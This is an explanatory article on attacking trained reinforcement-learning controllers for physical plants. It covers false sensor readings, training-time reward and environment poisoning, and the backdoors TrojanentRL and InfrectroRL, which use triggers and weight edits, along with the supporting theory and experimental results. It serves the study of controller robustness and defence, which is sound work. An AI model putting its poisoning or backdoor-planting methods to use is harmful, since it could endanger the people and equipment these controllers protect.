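# Adversarial State Perturbation of Trained Control Policies

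## What does it mean to attack a control policy that has already been learned?

Adversarial state perturbation is a way to make an automatic controller fail after it has finished learning. The attacker leaves the controller's software alone and alters, usually slightly, either the measurements the controller receives or the physical system it controls. These controllers are trained by reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning in which a program improves by trial and error against a numerical score. They operate cyber-physical systems, in which computers read sensors and move physical parts. Examples include robots, vehicles, power grids, building cooling systems and industrial plants.

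Such a controller has learned a policy, a rule that maps what it observes to the action it takes. Engineers often freeze the policy's parameters before putting it into use. Adversarial state perturbation starts from a good policy, unlike training-time poisoning, in which someone produces a bad policy by corrupting the rewards or data during learning.

### The control loop

Engineers call the thing being controlled the plant, whether it is an oven, a car or a refinery. A sensor measures something about the plant. An estimator filters out noise and fills in gaps in the measurements to produce a state estimate, a best guess at the quantities that matter. The policy uses this estimate to choose an action, which an actuator such as a valve or a motor carries out. The plant responds, and the sensor measures again. *Reinforcement Learning for Feedback-Enabled Cyber Resilience* (Huang, Huang and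 Zhu, 2021) describes the same cycle as sensing, reasoning and actuation.

Suppose a chemical reactor should stay at a fixed temperature. The reaction gives off heat and runs faster the hotter it gets, so without control, any deviation from the target grows by 20% per control step. An error of one degree becomes 1.2 degrees after one step, about 2.5 after five and more than six after ten. A trained controller reads the temperature at every step and adjusts the cooling so that the deviation shrinks instead. The reactor itself is still unstable, so it stays near the target only while the controller keeps making suitable corrections, and whether they are suitable depends on the temperature reading.

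### Reinforcement learning in outline

The standard model of such a problem is the Markov decision process (MDP). It consists of states, actions, transition probabilities (how likely each next state is, given the present state and action), rewards and a discount factor. "Markov" means that the present state contains everything from the past that affects what happens next. For the reactor, the state is the temperature deviation, the action is the cooling setting, and the transition probabilities account for both the 20% growth and the effect of the cooling. The reward is higher when the temperature is closer to its target.

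A learning algorithm does not aim at the next reward alone. It aims at the return, the sum of all future rewards with later ones counted for less:

$$G = r_0 + \gamma r_1 + \gamma^2 r_2 + \dots$$

Here $\gamma$ is the discount factor, a number between 0 and 1. *From Data to Valves* (Ali, Rehman and colleagues, 2026) describes, as an example, a controller for the chilled-water valves that cool hotel rooms. Its observation has 21 components, its action is a valve position between 0 and 100%, and each step lasts five minutes. The reward penalizes discomfort, energy use and abrupt valve movements. The discount factor is 0.98, so a reward nearly three hours away counts half as much as an immediate one.

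The Q-function gives the expected return of taking a particular action in a particular state and following the policy from then on. An optimal policy achieves the highest possible expected return, and Q* is its Q-function. Choosing the action with the highest Q* value in each state therefore controls the plant optimally. A policy is optimal only with respect to a particular MDP, including its reward function. For example, Ali and colleagues set a possible bonus for low energy consumption to zero because it would have rewarded a closed valve even as the rooms became uncomfortable.

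Exact solutions are also mostly infeasible. Demontis, Pintor and colleagues (2021) point out in *A Survey on Reinforcement Learning Security with Application to Autonomous Driving* that backgammon has about 10^20 states and driving usually has infinitely many. Deep reinforcement learning therefore approximates the policy or the Q-function with a neural network and adjusts the network until the return stops improving. The policy has then converged, though it may not be optimal. Huang and colleagues describe engineers putting a policy into use once it reaches optimality or "a satisfactory level of sub-optimality". Its performance is usually measured by the clean return, the total reward it collects without an attacker. A policy with a high clean return could still behave in almost any way on readings that never came up.

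### Why learned policies control physical equipment

Learned policies appeal to engineers mainly where classical design has stalled. LIGO, the American gravitational-wave observatory, must hold its suspended mirrors almost perfectly still, while the force of its own laser light makes some of their motions unstable. Tracey and Buchli (2025) explain in *Using AI to perceive the universe in greater depth* that too little correction lets the mirrors swing and too much amplifies the vibrations. Classical methods handle this trade-off under strong assumptions, such as linearity, and their performance at LIGO had plateaued.

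Buchli, Tracey and colleagues (2025), in *Improving cosmological reach of a gravitational wave observatory using Deep Loop Shaping*, trained a neural-network policy in simulation and ran it on the Livingston observatory in 2024 without further training there. The policy alone controlled the most difficult mirror motion, and it cut the noise that control injects between 10 and 30 hertz by a factor of more than 30. Linear controllers that the team derived by optimisation performed similarly in simulation, but the team judged them unfit for the real instrument, partly because they reacted aggressively to disturbances.

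This is the reactor's situation on real hardware, where a frozen policy stabilizes an unstable plant. The policy coped with normal seismic activity in runs totaling well over an hour. That is good evidence about how it handles ordinary disturbances, but hardly any evidence about how it handles disturbances chosen to defeat it, which the team had no reason to test.

In industry, Yokogawa (2025), a Japanese supplier of industrial automation, announced that several reinforcement-learning agents directly control acid gas removal at Aramco's Fadhili Gas Plant in Saudi Arabia. Yokogawa trained the agents in a simulator of the plant, then connected them to the existing control system so that its safety functions would remain available. The company initially reported that amine and steam use fell by 10 to 15% and power use by about 5%, though a detailed evaluation was still under way at the time.

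Installations like this remain uncommon. *The Challenges of Using Reinforcement Learning for Controlling Industrial Energy Systems* (2026) finds very few studies of real-world deployment in its field. The hotel agent of Ali and colleagues has so far run only in shadow mode, on 104 units, where its recommendations are logged but never executed. They also note that learned building controllers used outside simulation are typically trained offline and frozen at deployment. Freezing ensures that engineers install the same policy they tested, but it also gives an attacker a fixed target, since any weakness remains for as long as that policy is in use.

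### False readings and real pushes

An attacker on the control loop can change what the controller sees or change the plant.

An observation perturbation changes the reading a controller receives without changing the physical state. Suppose the reactor is one degree too hot and the attacker lowers the reading by one degree. The policy receives an on-target reading and makes no correction, so one step later the reactor is 1.2 degrees too hot. Every component has worked as designed, and the action would have been right if the reading had been true. *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning against Adversarial Perturbations on State Observations* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2020) formalizes this attack as the state-adversarial MDP (SA-MDP), in which an adversary replaces each observed state with another from an allowed set around the true one. The policy acts on the replacement, while the plant moves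 on from the true state. The paper gives the example of a car that plans its route from a faulty GPS position and drives into a wall.

An attacker can introduce the false value at several points. In *MDRC* (2026), a paper on traffic signals, the attacker interferes between the sensing layer and the signal controller by corrupting sensors, disrupting communication or removing some of the readings. Behzadan and Munir (2018), in *The Faults in Our π*s*, mention lasers that blind an autonomous vehicle's cameras.

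An actual-state perturbation changes the plant and leaves the sensors accurate. If a burst of extra heat takes the reactor from one degree too hot to four, the thermometer correctly shows four. The policy may still respond poorly because such large deviations were rare in training. The cooling equipment may also be too weak to bring the temperature back down, in which case no policy would help. Tampering with the actuator's command is also an actual-state perturbation, because it changes how much cooling the reactor gets.

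The effect of a change to the actual state can depend on when it happens. *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning Through Adversarial Attacks and Training* (Schott, Delas and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of an autonomous car about to change lanes. If the surrounding cars move after the car has chosen to change lanes but before it does so, its choice is based on traffic positions that are out of date. If they move after the lane change, the car observes their new positions before choosing its next action.

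Schott and colleagues also describe how the consequences differ. A false reading at one step affects the future only if it changes the action taken at that step, whereas a push on the plant alters everything that follows, whatever the policy does. In an unstable plant this difference fades quickly, because a wrong action turns the false reading into a real deviation, which then grows. Perturbations in reinforcement learning compound along the trajectory, as *Reward-Preserving Attacks For Robust Reinforcement Learning* (2026) stresses. This does not happen in supervised learning, where mislabeling one photograph does not make the next harder for an image classifier to label.

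The survey *Enhancing Security in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) counts observation perturbation, which alters the readings a policy receives, among the most extensively studied attacks in the field. In *Towards Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning against Environmental State Perturbation*, Wang and Liu (2025) object that such attacks usually require real-time access to the agent. Their own attacker rearranges the environment once, before the agent starts, and needs no access while it runs. In the cooking game Overcooked, a few onions or dishes left on the counters significantly reduced the rewards of standard agents.

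### What a threat model has to state

A policy can be robust only against a specified attacker, and a threat model describes that attacker. For the reactor, the threat model might specify an attacker who knows the policy's parameters, can shift the temperature reading by up to half a degree at every step, and wants the temperature to cross the safety limit. A test result obtained under this threat model may no longer apply if any part of it changes.

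The half degree is the perturbation budget, usually written $\epsilon$ (epsilon), the largest change the attacker may make at each step. A limit is necessary because an attacker who can display any temperature will defeat any policy that relies on the thermometer. Zhang and colleagues suggest basing the set of allowed changes on something physical, such as the sensor's known error bounds. Even then, an attack differs from sensor noise of the same size because random errors fall on both sides of the true value and partly cancel, while an attacker can push every reading the same way.

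Perturbation budgets are hard to compare across systems. *Demonstration-Guided Observation Attacks on Black-Box Safe Reinforcement Learning Controllers for Robotic Systems* (2026) writes the perturbed observation as $o_t + \delta_t$ and requires $\|\delta_t\|_\infty \le \epsilon$, so no single component of the observation may change by more than $\epsilon$. This limit applies in raw units, so the same $\epsilon$ can be negligible for one sensor and very large for another. Wang and Liu instead count misplaced objects, since a norm of this kind would make little sense in their setting.

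A per-step limit doesn't restrict how many steps the attacker may alter. Behzadan and Munir include frequency in the budget, for instance by allowing one altered camera frame in every N. Frequency matters a good deal. They report an experiment by Lin and colleagues on Atari games in which altering a quarter of the observations, at moments when the choice of action mattered most, did as much damage as altering all of them.

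Attacks also differ in what the attacker knows. A white-box attack uses the policy's parameters, and a black-box attack does not. (Some papers add "grey-box" for partial knowledge, so the labels do not always match between papers.) Demontis and colleagues concede that the white-box setting is often unrealistic but defend it as a worst-case test. "Black-box" can suggest a weaker attacker than the one a paper assumes. The attacker in *Demonstration-Guided Observation Attacks on Black-Box Safe Reinforcement Learning Controllers for Robotic Systems* has never seen the victim's parameters and has learned only from recordings of safe runs, which need not come from the victim. Yet it reads every observation as it arrives and replaces it before the policy acts, which requires considerable access to the robot. Knowledge of the plant is separate from knowledge of the policy. An attacker who knows that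 the reactor's deviation grows by 20% per step can plan ahead without knowing anything about the network.

What counts as success depends on the attacker's goal. One attacker may want to lower the return, which is the total reward the policy collects. The damage is then the gap between the clean return and the attacked return, measured with the attacker present. Another attacker may want to steer the system into a chosen state. Lin and colleagues also tried this, and in three of five Atari games they lured the agent to the target state within 40 steps about 70% of the time.

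A third possible goal is to cause a safety violation, which the return may not reveal. A brief excursion above the reactor's temperature limit barely lowers the total reward of a long run, but it may still damage the vessel. Behzadan and Munir point out that an attacker who perturbs the sensor input can cause a vehicle to collide even if its policy is provably safe.

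## How does this differ from poisoning the training?

Someone who poisons a controller's training usually has a target policy in mind, such as one that runs a reactor a few degrees too hot, and alters the learner's experience until that policy appears best. *Adversarial Sequential Decision Making* (2022), a tutorial from the Max Planck Institute for Software Systems, applies the same description to an attacker who simply wants poor performance, whose target can be any policy with a low enough return.

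A learner trains on records that each contain a state, an action, a reward and the next state. A poisoning attacker can falsify the rewards as they arrive, edit stored records, or change the training environment so that actions have different consequences. The learning algorithm still works as designed and converges, but to a solution of the problem the attacker has set.

### Falsified rewards and altered environments

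*Policy Poisoning in Batch Reinforcement Learning and Control* (Ma, Sun and colleagues, 2019) gives a small example. An agent in one of two states can stay where it is, for a reward of 1, or move to the other state, for a reward of 0. With a discount factor of 0.9, staying forever is worth 10, and moving once before staying is worth 9. The attacker swaps the rewards in the four stored records. The learner estimates the environment from those records and computes that moving forever is worth 10 and staying once before moving is worth 9. It therefore moves at every step, which earns nothing in the real environment.

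In any problem with finitely many states and actions, an attacker who can set the rewards freely can install any policy. The attacker picks Q-values that rank the desired action first in every state, then works backward to the rewards that produce them:

$$R(s,a) = Q(s,a) - \gamma\,\mathbb{E}_{s'}\big[\max_{a'} Q(s',a')\big]$$

Many reward functions would work, so Ma and colleagues look for the one closest to the true rewards. Finding it is a convex optimization problem and therefore tractable.

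They also poisoned a linear-quadratic regulator, a standard controller for systems with linear dynamics and a quadratic cost. The controller learned to drive a simulated vehicle from 400 recorded steps of random driving. The attacker changed the recorded rewards so that the vehicle stopped near the point (0, 1) instead of at the origin. The changes had a total size of 0.73, about 0.65% of the rewards' total size of 112.94 (both are square roots of sums of squares). The vehicle responded to errors in position and speed almost exactly as it did with clean data. Almost all of the change was in a constant term that sets the destination, so a test of how well the vehicle handles would probably not have revealed it. However, the attacker had the complete training set and knew the learning method.

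Rakhsha, Radanovic and colleagues (2020), in *Policy Teaching via Environment Poisoning*, change where actions lead without changing the rewards. In one version of their attack, any action that competes with the attacker's choice becomes more likely to lead to the worst state, while the attacker's preferred actions keep their true consequences. This is harder than falsifying rewards and sometimes impossible. If every state gives the same reward, changing where actions lead cannot make one policy better than another. They tested both attacks on a chain of four states, where the target policy was always to go right. Reward poisoning could always install this policy, but poisoning the dynamics became infeasible once the attacker required the policy to beat every alternative by more than 0.85 in average reward per step.

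### How large the manipulation must be

Huang and Zhu (2019), in *Deceptive Reinforcement Learning Under Adversarial Manipulations on Cost Signals*, work out how far falsified costs (negative rewards) can shift what a controller learns. They study Q-learning, which builds a table of Q-values from experience, and an attacker who always falsifies the cost of a given state and action in the same way. The learner still converges.

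Suppose no cost is off by more than $\delta$, and let $D$ be the largest resulting error in the Q-values. A Q-value is an immediate cost plus the discounted value of the next state. The immediate cost contributes an error of at most $\delta$, and the next state contributes at most $\gamma D$. So $D \le \delta + \gamma D$, which rearranges to the bound

$$\|\tilde{Q}^* - Q^*\| \le \frac{1}{1-\gamma}\,\|\tilde{c} - c\|$$

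where $c$ and $Q^*$ are the true costs and Q-values, and the tilde marks the falsified costs and what the controller learns from them. With a discount factor of 0.9, the Q-values move by at most ten times the falsification. With the 0.98 of the hotel cooling controller, the factor is 50.

Huang and Zhu (2020), in *Manipulating Reinforcement Learning*, call this result "No Butterfly Effect", since a tiny falsification cannot cause a huge change in the Q-values. It can still change the policy, because when two actions are almost equally good, a slight shift in their Q-values can change which one the controller chooses.

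The bound also implies a minimum effort for the attacker. To install a chosen policy $\pi^\dagger$, the attacker has to push the Q-values into the set $\mathcal{V}_{\pi^\dagger}$ where that policy's action is the best one in every state. The falsification must therefore satisfy

$$\|\tilde{c} - c\| \ge (1-\gamma)\inf_{Q\in\mathcal{V}_{\pi^\dagger}}\|Q - Q^*\|$$

If the attacker cannot reach this size, the learner will never adopt that policy.

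The formula's minimum falsification can be far below what an attack needs. In the two-state example, staying is worth 10 and moving 9, so the Q-values have to shift by at least 0.5 for the order to change, and the formula gives a minimum of 0.05. The attacker actually needs 0.5, because moving becomes the better policy only once its reported reward exceeds that of staying. The example also shows that a disastrous policy need not be hard to install. The gap of 1 between the Q-values is the loss from a single wrong move followed by good behavior, whereas an agent that moves at every step loses all 10.

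Huang and Zhu also give a condition under which an attacker can install the target policy by falsifying the costs in only some of the states, whatever the true costs are. The Q-learning results assume a finite table of states and actions, so they don't automatically apply to a neural network.

### The two attacks compared

Huang and colleagues distinguish attacks in the training, testing and execution phases, and adversarial state perturbation belongs to the execution phase. False sensor readings during training can produce a bad policy. During testing, they distort the evaluation, so engineers may approve a policy they should have rejected. During execution, they make a finished policy act wrongly, much as they would a conventional controller.

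| | Training-time poisoning | Adversarial state perturbation |
|---|---|---|
| When the attacker needs access | Before or during training | While the controller is in use |
| What the attacker corrupts | Rewards, data or training environment, and through them the policy | Sensor readings or the physical state; the policy stays the same |
| After the attacker leaves | The bad policy remains in control | The policy gets true readings again, but physical damage remains |
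| What an audit of the training data finds | Possibly the falsified entries | Nothing, because the data are clean |
| Retraining on clean data | Removes the bad policy | Produces another policy that may be just as vulnerable |

Ma and colleagues illustrate the difference with the video game Pong. An attacker who alters pixels on the screen can make a trained agent move its paddle down when it should move up, but only poisoning the training changes the agent's rule for choosing moves.

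Damage from poisoning lasts until someone replaces the policy. When an attack on a frozen policy ends, the policy goes back to choosing the actions it would have chosen without the attack. In an unstable plant, though, the deviation may by then be too large for the equipment to correct.

An audit of the training data can expose poisoning, but the auditor needs something to compare the data with, such as a protected copy or an independent calculation of the rewards. Changes of well under 1%, as in the vehicle example, would be easy to miss by inspection. Checking the data for consistency may not help either, because the attacks that Huang and Zhu call stealthy give the same false cost whenever the same state and action recur.

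A policy trained on clean data can still be vulnerable to state perturbation, because it relies on readings that an attacker can falsify and because it only approximates the optimal policy.

### Backdoors

A backdoor combines the two attacks. The attacker tampers with the policy in advance so that it behaves normally until a certain pattern, the trigger, appears in its observations. In the MPI-SWS tutorial's formulation, the tampered policy is identical to the optimal one in every state that normal operation reaches, so its clean return is the same and ordinary performance tests won't reveal the backdoor. The tutorial's example is a car that accelerates hard when a certain sticker is in view.

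Showing a poisoned policy its trigger is a form of observation perturbation. But the attacker built that weakness in during training, whereas an attacker facing an untampered policy has to find a reading that the policy happens to handle badly.

Earlier backdoors for reinforcement learning required access to the training process. *Beyond Training-time Poisoning* (Vyas, Caron and colleagues, 2025) presents two that do not. One of them, TrojanentRL, hides in the rollout buffer, library code that stores recent experience during training. When a white patch appears in the corner of the image, the altered buffer manipulates what the policy learns. Retraining from scratch with the same buffer plants the backdoor again. Vyas and colleagues reason that TrojanentRL defeats every defense based on retraining, but this assumes the defender keeps the compromised buffer, and retraining with a clean one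 would remove the backdoor.

The other attack, InfrectroRL, edits the weights of a trained policy and needs no training data. It changes one neuron in each layer so that together these neurons form a switch that responds only to the trigger and forces an action the attacker chose. An attacker could download a policy from a public repository, edit it this way, and upload it under a similar name.

Vyas and colleagues tested both on six Atari games. With the trigger present, the InfrectroRL policies took the attacker's chosen action at least 99% of the time and lost between 73% and 100% of their return. Without the trigger, they performed 85 to 100% as well as an untampered policy. TrojanentRL was much less consistent, forcing the chosen action 100% of the time in Beam Rider but only 23% in Space Invaders.

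Two existing defenses, BIRD and SHINE, failed against InfrectroRL in Pong, where scores run from −21 to 21. The policy still scored about −20 after either defense. The same defenses restored a policy with an older, training-time backdoor to a score of at least 20. These results are from video games, and Vyas and colleagues mention shifted sensor values only as a possible trigger in robots.

InfrectroRL also falls between the two columns of the table. The bad behavior is in the policy, as with poisoning, but an audit of the training data would not reveal it because the attacker never touched the data. Comparing the installed file with the original would expose the edit. Vyas and colleagues recommend checking the integrity of software components, tracking where a model came from, and monitoring it for anomalies while it runs.

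### Controllers that keep learning in service

Some controllers keep updating their policy while they operate. In these controllers, a false reading both prompts a wrong action now and enters the experience they learn from.

In the reactor example, a deviation grows by 20% per step. Suppose the policy applies 1.2 degrees of cooling for each degree of deviation it reads, which cancels the deviation in one step. An attacker then lowers every reading by one degree. Under a frozen policy, the reactor settles 1.2 degrees above its target, while the reading is only 0.2 degrees above. Once the attacker stops, a single correction brings the temperature back to its target.

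A policy that keeps learning will add a constant 0.2 degrees of cooling to bring the steady reading of 0.2 to zero. The reactor is then one degree too hot. When the attacker stops, the reactor runs 0.2 degrees too cold until the policy unlearns the extra cooling. The error is small here, but it outlasts the attack, which could not happen under the frozen policy.

Falsified readings can also corrupt the reward. Huang and Zhu give the example of an autonomous vehicle whose reward depends on its GPS-measured distance from a destination. Spoofed GPS signals make bad driving decisions look good. Tampering with an actuator has a similar effect, because the controller attributes the outcome to the action it chose, although the plant received a different one.

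Rakhsha and colleagues show that this attack can require little tampering when the learner is capable. Their attacker falsifies an action's consequences only when the action differs from the target policy. A good learning algorithm tries inferior actions less and less often, so the controller settles on the target policy and the average amount of tampering per step tends toward zero. In their simulations, the attack worked without any knowledge of the learning algorithm, although the attacker did know the true rewards and transition probabilities. An attacker who can also see the learner's current Q-values can adapt to them, which, according to the MPI-SWS tutorial, can reduce the number of rounds needed from exponential to polynomial in the number of states.

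Freezing the policy rules out poisoning only until the next round of training. If engineers use operating logs to train the controller's successor, any false readings in those logs become training data. King, Do and Chen (2023) study this kind of corruption in *Policy Poisoning in Batch Learning for Linear Quadratic Control Systems*. Their attacker falsifies the stored sensor readings of a linear-quadratic system before the learner trains on them, changing as little as possible to avoid detection. In several case studies, the attacker steered the learner toward a malicious policy.

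## Can a perfectly optimal policy be misled?

Suppose training gives a controller the exact Q* of its plant, and the controller always takes the best action. This policy is optimal assuming every reading is true. If an attacker can falsify the readings, the controller faces a different problem, and the policy may perform badly on it. The loss can range from a slight inefficiency to the whole return, depending on the plant and on how far the attacker can move the readings.

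### The control problem with an attacker in it

The state-adversarial MDP (SA-MDP) of Zhang and colleagues adds one ingredient to an ordinary MDP: a set $B(s)$ of the states that the attacker may display when the true state is $s$. For the reactor, with a budget of half a degree, $B(s)$ contains every temperature within half a degree of the true one. The attacker is a function $\nu$ that picks a reading $\nu(s)$ from this set. The value of a policy $\pi$ under attack is then

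$$\tilde V(s)=\sum_a \pi(a\mid \nu(s))\sum_{s'}p(s'\mid s,a)\,\big[R(s,a,s')+\gamma \tilde V(s')\big]$$

where $p$ gives the transition probabilities and $R$ the rewards. The false reading enters only through the choice of action.

The strongest attacker chooses readings that make this value as low as possible in every state. Zhang and colleagues prove that such an attacker exists for any fixed policy and needs no randomness. Finding it means solving an ordinary MDP, with the false readings as actions and the controller's losses as rewards.

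The attacker responds to a policy that engineers have already fixed. In a partially observable MDP, the usual model of imperfect sensors, reading errors follow set probabilities that do not depend on the policy.

### A three-state example

Zhang and colleagues illustrate the difference with three states arranged in a circle. In each state, the agent can stay or move on to the next. Moving on earns 1 in the first state but nothing in the other two, where staying earns 1. The optimal policy therefore leaves the first state and stays in the second. It earns 1 at every step, so its total discounted reward is 100 with a discount factor of 0.99.

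If the attacker can display any state at any time, the optimal policy is worth 0. When the agent is in the first state, the attacker displays the second, so the agent stays and earns nothing. When it is in the second or third, the attacker displays the first, so the agent moves on and earns nothing. An agent that ignores its readings and tosses a coin at every step still earns half the available reward.

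| Policy | Value under attack from state 1 | From state 2 | From state 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Optimal without an attacker | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Always stay | 0 | 100 | 100 |
| Always move on | 33.7 | 33.0 | 33.3 |
| Toss a coin | 50 | 50 | 50 |

Six of the eight deterministic policies use both actions, and these are worth 0 because the attacker can always display a state that triggers the wrong action. The other two are in the table, and neither does as well as the coin flip in every state. In an ordinary MDP, some deterministic policy is always at least as good as any random one. Randomness helps here because the attacker knows the odds but has to choose which state to display before the coin lands.

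The coin is not the best policy from every state either. Always staying is worth 100 from states 2 and 3. To match that, a policy must always stay when the display shows state 2 or 3. It must also always stay when the display shows state 1, since the attacker could otherwise display state 1 to make it leave. But then it never leaves state 1 and earns nothing there. So no policy is best from all three starting states, and an SA-MDP may have no optimal policy in the usual sense.

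These results show only that such cases exist, and the example is extreme. An attacker who can display any state makes the readings worthless, whereas a reading that is wrong by at most half a degree still gives a good deal of information about the temperature. The results also cover only policies that react to the current reading alone. An agent that could see its rewards could begin by staying, keep staying after a rewarded step, and move on after an unrewarded one. It would earn 99 from state 1 and 100 from the others, whatever the attacker displayed. Zhang and colleagues suggest looking at policies that use their history.

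### The reactor with a biased thermometer

Most industrial control is closer to the reactor than to three states in a circle. Let $x$ be the temperature deviation and $u$ the adjustment that the controller makes, so that

$$x_{t+1} = 1.2\,x_t + u_t$$

Each step costs $x^2 + u^2$, without discounting. The lowest possible future cost from a deviation $x$ is $Px^2$, where $P \approx 1.952$ is the positive solution of $P^2 - 1.44P - 1 = 0$. The optimal policy is $u = -Kx$, with gain $K = 1.2P/(1+P) \approx 0.794$. This policy shrinks each deviation to 0.406 of its size in one step.

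An attacker now adds a constant error $e$ to every reading. The controller applies $-0.794(x+e)$, so the deviation follows $x_{t+1} = 0.406\,x_t - 0.794\,e$ and settles at

$$x = -\frac{0.794}{1-0.406}\,e \approx -1.34\,e$$

If every reading is one degree too low, the reactor ends up 1.34 degrees too hot, and it gets 99% of the way there in five steps. No attacker with the same per-step budget can push it further from its target. Random errors with a standard deviation of one degree would cause a typical deviation of about 0.87 degrees, so deliberate errors are only moderately worse here.

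A false reading does shift the reactor's temperature under the exactly optimal policy, but only in proportion to the error $e$. The extra cost grows with the square of $e$, so it is about 1.86 per step for an error of one degree and 0.019 for a tenth of a degree. Choosing another gain $K$ would help very little. Any gain between 0.2 and 2.2 stabilizes the reactor, and the shift is then $K/(K-0.2)$ times the error, a factor that is always more than 1.1.

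This proportionality ends when the equipment reaches its limits. If the equipment can change the temperature by at most half a degree per step, no policy can bring the reactor back from a deviation of more than 2.5 degrees. A constant error of about 1.9 degrees is enough to push the reactor past that point, and the temperature then runs away.

### Optimal controllers without a safety margin

The factor of 1.34 is specific to this reactor. A controller that measures only some of the relevant quantities has to estimate the rest. For a linear plant with random noise, the optimal design is the linear-quadratic-Gaussian (LQG) controller, which combines an optimal estimator with an optimal gain. *Guaranteed Margins for LQG Regulators*, a 1978 paper by the control theorist John Doyle, showed that such a controller is not guaranteed to tolerate any amount of modeling error, however small.

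Doyle's counterexample is an unstable plant with two state variables, one sensor and one actuator. The design depends on two weights, one for how heavily the cost function penalizes deviations and one for how strong the random disturbances are. Setting both to 60 gives a controller gain of 10 and an estimator gain of 10. The loop then becomes unstable if its overall gain rises by a factor of more than $1 + 1/(10\times10) = 1.01$, which happens if the sensor reads slightly more than 1% too high. The reactor's controller, by comparison, remains stable if the readings are multiplied by anything from 0.26 to 2.77.

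The same algebra gives the effect of a constant false reading. In Doyle's plant, an error of $e$ shifts the measured quantity by $e$ times the product of the two gains, or $100e$. Larger weights raise that factor without limit, yet the controller remains exactly optimal for its stated problem. So harm in a linear loop is proportional to the false reading, but optimality does not limit the constant of proportionality. Engineers can calculate this factor before installing a linear controller, and would reject one as fragile as Doyle's.

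### When the best operating point is a safety limit

The reactor's cost rises slowly near its minimum, so small errors increase it only slightly. Small errors can do more harm if the best operating point lies on a boundary. Suppose the yield increases with temperature up to a limit above which the vessel may fail. The optimal policy then holds the reactor exactly at the limit. If the readings are a tenth of a degree too low, the true temperature settles 0.134 degrees above the limit. An error in the other direction only reduces the yield a little. To stay safe against any error up to $\epsilon$, the controller would have to aim at least $1.34\epsilon$ below the limit, which would reduce the yield even when the readings are accurate.

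Liu, Guo and colleagues prove a general version of this in *On the Robustness of Safe Reinforcement Learning under Observational Perturbations* (2022). They study constrained MDPs, in which a policy must maximize its reward while keeping a separate safety cost, such as the expected amount of speeding, within a threshold $\kappa$. They call a policy tempting if it gets more reward than the best safe policy. Every tempting policy must break the constraint, because no safe policy gets more reward than the best safe one.

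If tempting policies exist, the optimal policy has an expected safety cost of exactly $\kappa$, the safety threshold. A policy with a lower expected cost could follow a tempting policy a small fraction of the time and get more reward while staying within the threshold, so it would not be optimal. The proof assumes that policies can mix behaviors in this way, and the cost equals $\kappa$ on average rather than in every run. An attacker who raises the expected cost at all therefore makes the optimal policy unsafe.

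An attacker can therefore also cause violations by trying to increase the reward. False readings that make an optimal safe policy earn more turn it into a tempting policy, which is unsafe by definition. Someone who monitored only the reward would see an improvement.

Liu and colleagues tested this on simulated cars, drones and four-legged "ants". In the Run task, the robot earns reward for speed but incurs a cost for exceeding a speed limit or leaving its track. In the Circle task, it earns reward for circling but must stay inside a region smaller than the circle. They trained policies with a standard safe-learning method, then let an attacker alter each component of the observation by up to 0.05 for the cars and 0.025 for the others. The table shows the effect of the reward-maximizing attack, averaged over five training runs with 50 episodes each.

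| Task | Reward, clean → attacked | Safety cost, clean → attacked |
|---|---|---|
| Car, Run | 561 → 625 | 0.2 → 184 |
| Drone, Run | 346 → 359 | 0 → 79 |
| Ant, Run | 703 → 714 | 1.3 → 121 |
| Car, Circle | 447 → 296 | 1.3 → 89 |
| Drone, Circle | 707 → 122 | 4.6 → 20 |
| Ant, Circle | 187 → 232 | 4.5 → 81 |

The safety cost rose in all six tasks. The reward rose in four, but for the car and the drone in the Circle task it fell so far that an operator would probably have noticed.

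The direction of the perturbation mattered a great deal. Liu and colleagues also tried an attack that changes the policy's actions as much as possible. When they applied it only in risky states, it raised the car's cost in the Run task to just 3.7. Applying it in every state reduced the reward effectively but often had little effect on the safety cost, perhaps because a robot that performs badly stays away from dangerous regions.

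However, these policies were trained networks, not exact optima. The theorem shows that a constrained optimum has no slack, but the experiment cannot separate the damage caused by the lack of slack from the damage caused by the networks' errors.

### The case that the optimum is already robust

Li, Zhang and colleagues (2025) defend the optimal policy in *Towards Optimal Adversarial Robust Reinforcement Learning with Infinity Measurement Error*. They accept that an SA-MDP can lack a best policy, but argue that this is only because of a few exceptional states. In most states, they say, the best action is the same for the true state and the displayed one.

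To make this precise, they shrink the attacker's options to

$$B^*(s)=\{\hat s\in B(s):\ a^*(\hat s)=a^*(s)\}$$

Here $a^*(s)$ is the action with the highest Q* value in state $s$, so the attacker may display only states with the same optimal action as the true state. The resulting model is called the intrinsic state-adversarial MDP. In it, the policy that is optimal without an attacker is also the best policy under attack, from every starting state. The attacker can never change this policy's action, so the policy earns as much as it would with true readings, and no policy can earn more.

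The theorem is correct, but its assumption rules out any attack that could hurt the optimal policy. An earlier version of the work, *Towards Optimal Adversarial Robust Q-learning with Bellman Infinity-error* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2024), made the same assumption more explicitly, stating that no permitted perturbation changes the best action in any state. In both versions, the practical conclusion depends on how rare exceptions to this assumption are.

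Li and colleagues use theory and experiments to argue that these exceptional states are rare. Their main theorem is that every exceptional state lies within $\epsilon$ of either a tie, where two actions are equally good, or a point where Q* jumps and the best action changes. They describe ties as almost nonexistent in complex tasks and estimate the volume of the exceptional region at about $\epsilon^d$, where $d$ is the number of state variables, which is practically zero when $d$ is large. They also show frames from three Atari games in which altered pixels leave the best move unchanged. Agents they trained with a new method based on this theory scored almost the same in four Atari games with and without an attack.

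### How rare are the exceptions?

The volume estimate does not hold for most control problems. Li and colleagues prove it only for a continuous Q* with a finite number of tie states. But if one action is best in one region and another is best in the region next to it, the two must tie all along the border. With $d$ state variables, this border generally has $d-1$ dimensions (a curve for two variables, a surface for three), so it contains infinitely many tie states when there are two or more variables. For those problems, the estimate therefore applies only if a single action is best practically everywhere, in which case the controller could always take that action without using sensors.

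The volume within $\epsilon$ of a border is proportional to $\epsilon$, not to $\epsilon^d$ as it is for a single point. With ten state variables, each between 0 and 1, and a budget of 0.05 per variable, a single tie point makes one ten-billionth of the volume exceptional. A flat border across the middle makes a tenth of it exceptional, and that share would be the same with a hundred variables. Jumps in Q* raise the same problem, because an attacker can exploit every state within $\epsilon$ of a surface of jump points, even though the jump points themselves have zero volume, as Li and colleagues point out.

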